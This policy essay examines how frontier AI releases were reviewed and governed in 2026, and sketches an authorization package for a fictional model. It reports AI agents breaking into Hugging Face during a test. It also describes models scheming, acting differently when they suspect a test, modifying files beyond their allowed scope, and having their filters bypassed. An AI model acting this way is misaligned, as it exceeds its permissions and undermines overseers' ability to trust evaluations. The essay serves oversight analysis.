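Trump was due to sign an earlier version on May 21. The White House postponed the ceremony over concerns that the order could make American companies less competitive. The version he signed 12 days later cut the review window from 90 days to 30. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* reports that the length of the window was among his objections to the draft.

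GPT-6 Astra shows how much the change matters. OpenAI announced on August 7 that the model might have reached its Critical level for cybersecurity, and released it on September 3. A 90-day review starting on the day of the announcement would have run until November 5, a serious delay for a company whose rivals release models every few months. But the UK's AI Security Institute didn't have time to finish its tests of Astra before the launch. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review may be too short to identify the risks, and that it will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

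### How voluntary it was in June

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic disputed the controls but had to take the models offline, according to Fortune (2026).

The legal basis was doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls the export regulations a strained fit. A Biden-era rule would have created a control category for model weights, the files that make up a trained model, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in 2025.

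The Office of Personnel Management kept its unauthorized systems running because it needed them to pay retirees, whereas the Commerce Department had no such reason to keep Fable running. Officials can evidently halt a live product when they don't depend on it, but the Commerce Department halted Fable without a public standard that Anthropic could have tried to meet.

Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied on June 26 and called the limited preview a short-term step while the government developed its framework, according to *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026). Hours later, Anthropic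 announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). On July 8, OpenAI got what Axios called a "green light" for a broad launch.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the liberal Center for American Progress argues that these steps amount to licensing and that the treatment of Anthropic serves as an implicit threat to every other developer. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that is usually friendly to industry, reaches the same view and calls the order a "de facto involuntary" preapproval regime.

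Their argument is strong for what happened in June. OpenAI had watched the government take a competitor's product off the market two weeks earlier, so it could hardly treat a request as optional. But both episodes came before the framework existed, so they are weak evidence of how it works now. Conner also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

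### The framework since August

On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, and it doesn't require anyone to publish the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

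The next day, White House staff went over the document with companies, including Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies without an invitation did not learn what was in it, and that it was unclear whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner. By September, a coalition from the left and the right was asking the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. Small developers can't plan for a review when only their larger competitors have read its terms. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the things outsiders didn't know.

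The clearest known case of a reviewed model is GPT-6 Astra. The day before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the voluntary review of Astra a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He was speaking on stage with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, where he had little incentive to criticize the review. The launch followed the release order in the framework. A limited set of organizations got Astra first, and ordinary ChatGPT subscribers were due to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

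These accounts don't include when the government got access to Astra, what it found, or whether it asked for changes. They also don't show that the NSA's director formally designated Astra a covered model, although the threshold would seem to serve little purpose if Astra fell below it.

### A review with no decision at the end

The NSA's designation resembles the *categorize* step of federal authorization, and the 30 days of access are an assessment. Early release to trusted partners resembles a condition on who may use a system, but nothing corresponds to the *authorize* step.

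Suppose the NSA concludes that a model can break into a hospital's network without help. The order doesn't require anyone to decide whether that risk is acceptable. The developer may release the model when the 30 days are up, or leave the program earlier. It doesn't have to write a plan of action and milestones for the weaknesses the testers found, and the government doesn't have to monitor the model after release. The developer accepts any remaining risk under its own safety framework.

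One advantage of this is that nobody in government has vouched for the model. A company whose model goes through the NSA's tests gets no label like the one FedRAMP gave GCC High, and it remains responsible for its own decision. But customers who hear that a model has been through federal review may well assume that it passed, and they can't find out what the testers thought.

The government's handling of GPT-5.6 in June was closer to a real authorization, because an informal request gave officials much of an authorizing official's power. They limited who could use the model and later lifted the limit. But nobody published a signed decision, the evidence behind it or the reasons for changing it. In 2013, by contrast, Marilyn Tavenner signed a memo that described the risk of opening HealthCare.gov, and Congress could question her about it.

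### Liu's proposal for outside assessors

The secrecy would matter less if someone outside the NSA checked its work. Mingyan Liu proposed a way to arrange such a check in October, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the right expertise can catch a mistake.

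The order's text is a little less clear than this. Treasury and CISA share the work of building the benchmark, and the sentence about the director's "determination" could refer to the threshold, to individual models or to both. But WSGR Data Advisor also reads it as giving the director the decision on each model. Everyone the director must consult works for the executive branch. If the NSA wrongly scored a model below the threshold, the developer could release it without the 30-day review, and outsiders would probably never know.

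Liu wants the Defense Department to use federally funded research and development centers as assessors. These are private or university-run organizations that work mainly for the government. Liu names four, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a center run by MITRE. They already have cleared staff and secure buildings, which should limit the cost and delay of adding another step. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as in FedRAMP.

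Liu borrows FedRAMP's division of labor but not its payment arrangement, under which Microsoft chose and paid the assessors of GCC High. The centers on Liu's list don't depend on AI companies for money, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they would not lose a client by writing a harsh report.

An assessor that is independent of the developer can still lack good evidence. MITRE never got to test all of HealthCare.gov before it launched, and FedRAMP's own reviewers, who had no financial tie to Microsoft, never received all the diagrams they asked for. An assessor needs some way to hold up the release until the developer cooperates, but a developer can leave a voluntary program if it dislikes the questions.

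The proposal also creates a new conflict of interest. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, and the centers already work for the agencies responsible for the benchmark. Liu counts those relationships as an advantage, and they would certainly help the centers start quickly. But Liu's complaint is that nobody checks the NSA, and a center that called the NSA's benchmark badly designed would be criticizing one of its main customers. An assessor funded by Congress or a civilian department would be freer to criticize the benchmark.

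A more basic problem is that the order contains no authorization, although Liu writes that "final authorization" would stay with federal agencies. FedRAMP's assessors report to officials who must decide whether to authorize a service. Better evidence would make the order's designation more accurate, but it would not give anyone the job of deciding what to do about the model.

Liu's other recommendation, which is easier to adopt, is that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, based on what an organization does. Conner points out that the administration could currently give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model, deny it to the Democrats, and keep both decisions secret. There is no sign that the administration has done anything like this, but published criteria would make such favoritism much harder.

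### The Joint Commitment of September 29

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after their executives met Trump at the White House. It came two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers of protection:

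- controls on what the models can do
- internal monitoring of whether those controls work
- independent audits
- oversight by the board

According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies' controls must monitor a model's "capabilities and alignment", so the agreement covers more than the order's benchmark does. The staff responsible for oversight must have enough power to stop models from hacking into other systems. Outside evaluators assess the safeguards, and an independent board committee reviews internal reports on them.

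This list covers most of an authorization process, including the monitoring that the executive order leaves out. But as publicly described, the board committee reviews findings and has no duty to approve or refuse a release. The fourth point may change little at OpenAI, which already has a board committee that can delay releases.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. He said it was very hard for outsiders to examine such complex models, and that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misused them. That would punish criminals who use a model, but not a developer that skipped its audit.

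Self-policing depends on executives listening to their own staff. According to Duball, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI employees had raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in and that the company had ignored them. An auditor might have heard those concerns if the company had let the auditor talk to the right people.

*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the agreement "in many ways a positive step" toward a standard for self-regulation, but noted that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only "robust legal liability", regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive,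 described the agreement as a start, which is about all it is. But six competitors have publicly accepted that outsiders should check their safeguards, which gives critics something specific to ask for.

### What makes an auditor independent

The main gap in the audit promise is that the agreement calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and discloses this. Stricter rules on who may audit would probably bring Schellman business.

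The criticism is still correct, and the GCC High case supports it. Desai describes a firm that helps a developer design its safety controls and then audits them, much as Kratos both advised Microsoft and assessed it. Desai also warns that a firm can agree to examine only a narrow part of a system, and that customers then mistake a favorable report for an endorsement of the whole system.

Desai's remedies include minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial ties before the work begins, published methods, and outside review of the auditor's work. Reports should also list what the auditor left out. This would take little effort and would help readers judge how far to trust the result. For example, a report might state that the auditor tested a model's filters but did not see how the company monitors its own staff's use of the model.

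Accreditation is a weaker safeguard. Kratos was accredited, and FedRAMP still distrusted its work. A strict accreditation rule could also exclude METR, which is a research group rather than an accounting or compliance firm. METR's reviews of Anthropic are among the most critical and informative outside assessments of any laboratory. Desai recommends accreditation only "where appropriate" and wants both technical evaluators and assurance professionals involved, which would allow METR to take part.

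None of these remedies changes who chooses and pays the auditor. Rajeev Gupta, a co-founder of the insurance company Cowbell, suggested in June that the laboratories fund a public-private body backed by regulatory authority. If that body also assigned the auditors, a laboratory would still pay for the audit but could not replace a firm that wrote an unfavorable report. Anthropic has taken a partial step by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust a veto over the choice of reviewers.

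Someone also has to act on what the auditor finds. In Desai's example, an evaluator finds a serious vulnerability in a frontier model, and the developer then decides whether to fix it, test further or restrict the release. Under the Joint Commitment, that decision stays with the company that wants to sell the model.

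## Laws and bills that would make someone answerable for a release

Companies can break the Joint Commitment without penalty, but some of their other safety promises now have legal force. California can fine a large AI company that breaks its own published safety framework or misleads the public about it, and New York and Illinois will have similar powers from January 2027. The European Union can impose much larger fines. All these rules make the company answerable, but none requires a named executive to certify that a model is safe enough to release, and the main proposals in Congress don't appear to either.

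Since 2002, American securities law has required the chief executive and chief financial officer of every public company to personally certify its financial reports. They can go to prison for certifying a report they know to be false.

| Law | In force | Who answers | For what | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Large developers | Missing documents, unreported incidents, false statements, breaking their own framework | $1 million per violation |
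| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Large developers | Much the same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Large developers | Violations of the act, which includes a yearly audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Fines since August 2026 | Companies that provide general-purpose models | Breaking the act's duties for those models | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

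### California's SB 53

SB 53 places its main duties on companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires such a company to publish a safety framework and comply with it. By the time it releases a model, the company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and of the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The framework must describe how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively within the company. The company chooses who makes that decision and how much risk to accept.

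Only the state attorney general can sue for the fines, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. The section covers broken promises, false statements and missing reports, and it sets no penalty for individual executives. A company could publish a weak framework, follow it exactly and release a model that helps an attacker do $1 billion of damage without violating SB 53, though the victims could try to sue it under other laws.

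A company can also change its promises, as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might have reached its Critical level. A company moving that fast could apparently relax its framework at the start and explain the change after the launch. There is no sign that OpenAI did this.

Earlier versions of the bill were tougher. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company at the threshold. They also exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

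That last change may have mattered in the summer of 2026. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Scott Wiener, the legislator behind the law, called this omission a mistake. Most of the law's categories of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

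The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) examines how California should put the law into practice. It endorses the basic design, in which companies use their expertise to devise precautions and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. It predicts that this evidence will inform later policy. But after a year, much remains open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports. The paper also recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

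Checking compliance is the weakest part of SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance". Enforcement has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

California may go further. On November 18, 2026, the state released recommendations for government-set baseline standards and mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. Critics called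 that requirement technically infeasible, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* (2025).

The new recommendations would let officials stop a dangerous model, but the announcement doesn't mention requiring an executive to certify that a model is safe. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no California law currently sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release. A recent law, SB 813, creates a system of approved auditors, but developers don't have to use them. An audit would count as relevant evidence in a later lawsuit over harm from the model.

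### New York and Illinois

Other governments are also building their rules around published safety frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* calls this an emerging consensus. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is very close to SB 53, but it gives companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of SB 53's 15 days. A 2026 amendment cut the RAISE Act's maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

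The New York law, the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement names the company's main owners and three contact people, and the company can owe $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information. The contacts only have to receive officials' questions, not vouch for a model, and no government official approves a release as part of the filing. The act also preserves the company's right to argue that someone or something else caused a harm.

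A signature requirement could still come later, because the act creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The department's cybersecurity regulation already requires banks and insurers to state each year that they complied, or admit in writing that they did not, and both the highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer must sign. The AI office might try to require similar signed statements about safety frameworks, although a developer could argue in court that the act doesn't give it that power.

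In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits begin in 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). They test whether a company followed its own framework, so they could catch a company that skipped tests it had promised to run, but not one that had promised too few tests.

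In all three states, only the attorney general can seek these fines. California also lets employees sue a company that retaliates against them for reporting a danger, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

### The EU's code of practice

The European rules come closest to requiring a written acceptance of risk. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning severe harms that could spread widely. A code of practice describes one way to comply. Following it is optional, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, but the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's requirements for these models since August 2, 2026. The Commission can fine a company and require it to restrict or withdraw a model.

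Under the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a company must decide in advance how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable. For the main dangers, it defines measurable levels based on what a model can do, including at least one level that the model has not reached. It then applies a safety margin to allow for inaccurate tests, safeguards that people get around, and abilities that improve after the assessment. The company may develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

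The company still chooses how much risk to tolerate. But CSET, the Georgetown center that published Carroll's study, points out that fixing the criteria beforehand is meant to stop the company from loosening them just before a release. CMS similarly loosened its requirements before it opened HealthCare.gov.

The company must normally give the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market. The report must justify accepting the risks, list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how the company decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. OpenAI has signed the code, but the system card for GPT-6 Astra described the release decision in one sentence. If OpenAI followed the code, the AI Office should have received a much fuller account than the public did.

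Another commitment requires signatories to define who manages systemic risk at every level of the organization, give those people adequate resources and promote a healthy risk culture. The code separates four jobs: overseeing the work, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring the people who manage them, and giving independent assurance that the measures are adequate. A regulator could therefore find out whose job it was to deal with a particular danger. But nobody has to sign the acceptance of risk, and any fine falls on the company.

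### Proposals in Congress

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a bill with a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also stop states from enforcing some of their own AI laws.

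A duty of care would go further than SB 53, because a company could keep every promise in its framework and still violate the duty. If the government had only the power to block a release, a developer could release a model unless the government acted in time, so that power is weaker than an authorizing official's power to refuse.

Three senators were running the talks: majority leader John Thune, a Republican; Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They had not published a text by mid-September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Neither account of the draft mentions an executive who would certify a release. A separate bill would have created an AI safety board with access to models 45 days before release, 15 days more than the longest review under Executive Order 14409. The bill stalled on September 29.

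Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a different plan on October 7. Under it, NIST would set safety standards, government and outside testers would check models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers comply. A committee aide told Roll Call that enforcement was undecided and could include civil or criminal penalties (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Criminal penalties might apply to individuals, but the plan as reported doesn't identify who would be responsible.

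Anthropic had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on October 16. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). That would be hard to prove before a release, when the danger is usually only predicted. Evaluators would not need a license. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that part.

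In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation that would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside laboratories, and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Blocking training has an advantage over blocking a release, because no customer depends on the model yet. Neither the reported terms of Anthropic's bill nor the main points of Amodei's plan include a certificate signed by a chief executive.

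### What executives sign under Sarbanes-Oxley

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after huge accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, whose leaders denied knowing about them. Section 302 requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer each to certify, for every quarterly and annual report, that they have read it, that as far as they know it contains no materially false or misleading statement, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances.

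The certificate also covers how the executives get their information. They confirm that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, have designed those controls so that important facts reach them, and have evaluated whether the controls work. They must also have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses in the controls and any fraud by managers.

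Section 906 requires a shorter certificate and carries the criminal penalties. An executive who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. If the executive does so willfully, the limits rise to $5 million and 20 years. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can bring civil cases over false certificates under section 302. Under section 304, if misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the two executives may have to repay a year's bonuses and profits from selling its stock. In *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), a federal appeals court ruled that this applies even when someone else committed the misconduct.

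Criminal cases under section 906 are rare. The first chief executive charged was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Weston Smith, a former finance chief, testified against him after pleading guilty to charges that included a false certification. Scrushy said he had not known about the fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. In 2009, a judge in a civil suit found him responsible and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. Prosecutors have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt what an executive knew, and when they can do that, they can usually charge ordinary fraud as well.

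It is hard to tell whether the signature changed what executives do. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that companies manipulated their accounting estimates less after the act, but did more to reach profit targets through business decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Such decisions are harder for an auditor to challenge and can hurt the company. The act also tightened the rules for auditors, so neither change can be attributed to the signature alone.

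A cleaner test came in the summer of 2002, when the SEC ordered the leaders of more than 900 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent accounts. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2006) found that investors rewarded companies whose executives certified. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no such effect. Both papers measured how investors reacted, which is only indirect evidence about how executives behaved.

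Executives certify their companies' accounts against detailed standards set by an outside body, and an independent auditor checks the annual figures. AI safety has no comparable standard for an acceptable risk of catastrophe. An executive who certified that a model was "safe" would be giving an opinion, which prosecutors could hardly prove false. A certificate that the company had run every test in its framework and published the results honestly would be much easier to check.

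Some AI executives already certify their companies' reports under Sarbanes-Oxley. Alphabet's chief executive does, and Anthropic's would have to if the company goes public as planned. Section 302 covers the whole report, so it could apply to a false statement about AI safety if the statement mattered to investors. But the law protects shareholders, and a release could profit them while exposing everyone else to a serious risk.

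### The case against personal liability

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). One fear is that leading companies will support rules too expensive for smaller rivals to follow. But a signature costs very little, and the state laws already apply their main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The experts who led drafting of the EU's safety chapter expected it to cover only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

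The more serious danger is that companies will write an easy standard and then truthfully certify that they met it. Personal liability does nothing to prevent this. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), twenty organizations urged Senate leaders to let the government set binding standards and to make independent audits mandatory. Even then, regulators and companies would hire from the same small group of experts. After working on Carnegie's report, one of its writers joined the California office that receives incident reports, another joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers joined OpenAI. These moves don't show bias, but they make published standards and open reasoning more important.

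Personal liability could delay releases, since fear of blame already slows the military officials Carroll studied. But a chief executive has an incentive to release quickly, because every week of delay loses the company sales and lets competitors catch up. Personal liability would counter that incentive, though a very harsh penalty could make executives too cautious about releasing models that would help people.

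A related concern is that legislators will write technical requirements that soon go out of date. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, supports mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A law could also avoid this problem by requiring an executive to vouch for the company's published evidence without specifying any particular test, so the tests could improve without a change to the certificate.

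Critics also fear that a named person will become a scapegoat. A bad release can result from decisions by hundreds of people, and a company might assign the signing to a safety officer who has no real power to stop a launch. Sarbanes-Oxley bars companies from delegating the signature this way by requiring the chief executive and finance chief to sign. Those executives can still protect themselves by collecting similar certificates from their subordinates, which is common practice. At HealthSouth, the finance chief pleaded guilty, but a jury acquitted the chief executive. Lawmakers could reduce the risk of scapegoating by relying more on civil penalties, which require less proof, and by sparing a signer who disclosed a problem that others then ignored.

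The hardest objection to answer is that executives will avoid written warnings. If the law punishes executives only when they knew about a danger, it encourages them not to find out. Marilyn Tavenner may have opened HealthCare.gov without knowing that her security chief had recommended refusing authorization. A penalty for knowingly accepting an unreasonable risk would have given her staff another reason not to tell her.

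SB 53 would make it harder for a director to claim that nobody had raised a concern. It requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report dangers and to brief officers and directors every quarter, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. California and New York also exempt the risk assessments they receive on internal use from public records requests, so employees can write frankly with less fear of publicity. These measures only help if someone does an assessment or makes a report.

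Sarbanes-Oxley deals with ignorance more directly by requiring executives to certify that their controls bring them important information. A chief executive who had arranged never to hear bad news would be signing a false certification, even if they knew of nothing wrong in the rest of the report.

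## Designing an authorization for a frontier model, and where the comparison fails

No AI company has to assemble a full authorization package for a model, with a named signer and an end date. To show what one might contain, suppose a company called Larkfield wants to release Tern, a model that answers questions, writes software and can work alone for a day at a time. The company, the model and all of the model's test results and limits are fictional. The design follows NIST's steps but changes them where CMS, OPM and FedRAMP ran into trouble.

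### What Larkfield asks permission to run

The authorization boundary covers:

- the weights, with a digital fingerprint so that nobody can replace them under the same name
- the safeguards, meaning Tern's standing instructions, the filters on requests and answers, and a monitor that can stop a task partway through
- the tools, which are web search and an isolated computer, or sandbox, for running code
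- the permitted users, who are paying adults on Larkfield's servers and 30 vetted security firms that get looser filters

The boundary excludes downloadable copies, versions that customers retrain, and Larkfield's use of Tern to build its successor. Each would need a separate decision.

An authorization needs to specify more than "the model", because the same weights can behave very differently with different instructions and software around them. After its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July, OpenAI used the same kind of test to measure how often a model would try to compromise the computers around it. Adding the public ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could cut the rate more than a hundredfold, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A signer who saw only the safer result and approved the bare weights would be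 approving a much more dangerous system than the one tested.

Larkfield then gives Tern a capability category, much as an agency rates a website low, moderate or high. Tern can break into ordinary company networks without help but fails against hardened ones, so Larkfield rates it high for hacking. It rates Tern low for biology. The high rating means longer tests and stricter conditions.

The rating describes what Tern can do, not how likely it is to hurt anyone. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that older industries set limits on how likely harm can be. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death per plant as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.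 Larkfield can't calculate a comparable figure for Tern because there is no long record of accidents with similar models.

### The safety case

Tern's package has the usual federal contents, including the assessor's full report and a plan of action and milestones. It also includes a written recommendation for or against release from Larkfield's head of security, because Marilyn Tavenner may never have seen Teresa Fryer's recommendation at CMS. The main addition is a safety case.

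According to Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, a safety case is a structured argument that has to state its scope, the safety objectives, the reasons for thinking that the system meets them, and the evidence for each reason. Reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe. In the paper's sample case, the developer tries to show that a model has less than a one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people. The developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to cause such an event even if it tries.

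Larkfield could use that argument for biology but not for hacking, since Tern clearly can hack. For hacking, Larkfield has to argue that its safeguards will hold and that Tern won't misuse its abilities. This is much harder, and Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of more dangerous systems.

A safety case is still better than a stack of documents because the developer has to explain why the evidence is sufficient. A safety case for HealthCare.gov would have put HHS's claim that there were no open high-risk problems next to the fact that nobody had tested the whole system.

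An outside review of a real safety case found that important details were missing. Six people spent about a day a week for three months reviewing Google DeepMind's published case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they praised the case for being unusually explicit. But they couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment, whether "the model" included tools and memory, or how long the conclusion was supposed to hold. "Internal deployment" could have meant one research team or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

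The reviewers also disputed a central premise, that an AI would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do severe harm. In July 2024 a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and nobody had hidden anything. The crash shows that one change can do enormous damage if ordinary checks let it through, though because it was an accident, it doesn't show that deliberate sabotage would be easy.

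Experts disagree about how well safety cases suit AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) favors learning from older safety-critical industries, where engineers update a safety case throughout a system's life. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the method was developed for mature technology and may create a false sense of safety when risks are hard to model. Little empirical evidence shows that safety cases prevent accidents, though Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners think they work.

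According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), nobody can justify a deployment decision without sufficiently understanding the system and the argument. For Tern, the signer must therefore explain in their own words why they accept each serious risk. Henry Chao, by contrast, recommended opening HealthCare.gov in a memo that he said others had mostly written.

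### The assessment and the decision

A public body assigns Tern's independent assessor. Larkfield pays the assessor but can't choose or replace it. The assessor gets six weeks, access to staff and the right to publish a summary.

Real assessors have had much less. METR planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but spent six after OpenAI invited its team back twice. OpenAI set the scope and could redact non-public information. METR took no payment, but it disclosed in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that its staff worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. This worry affected some judgments about drafting and redaction, although METR stands by its conclusions. An assessor that Larkfield could not keep out would have less reason to worry about this.

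Tern's assessor reports three findings. One trick gets past the filters and obtains hacking help in 3 of 200 attempts. Tern occasionally changes files outside the folder a user gave it, and the monitor catches nine in ten of these cases. In a fifth of the trials, Tern wrote that it suspected a test, so its good behavior may not be typical, even in the other trials.

Larkfield's chief executive makes the decision and can't delegate it. The chief executive orders staff to block the trick and has the assessor retest the filters before launch. The file problem goes into the plan of action and milestones, with a repair due in 60 days. Nobody knows how to fix the last problem, so the chief executive accepts it in writing.

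The authorization limits Larkfield to serving 20,000 people for the first four weeks, and lets it expand after that only if the monitor has found no confirmed case of Tern reaching a system outside its sandbox. This condition is easier for an outsider to check than OpenAI's condition for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it would expand access to the model's advanced hacking abilities once it was confident of "the right calibration".

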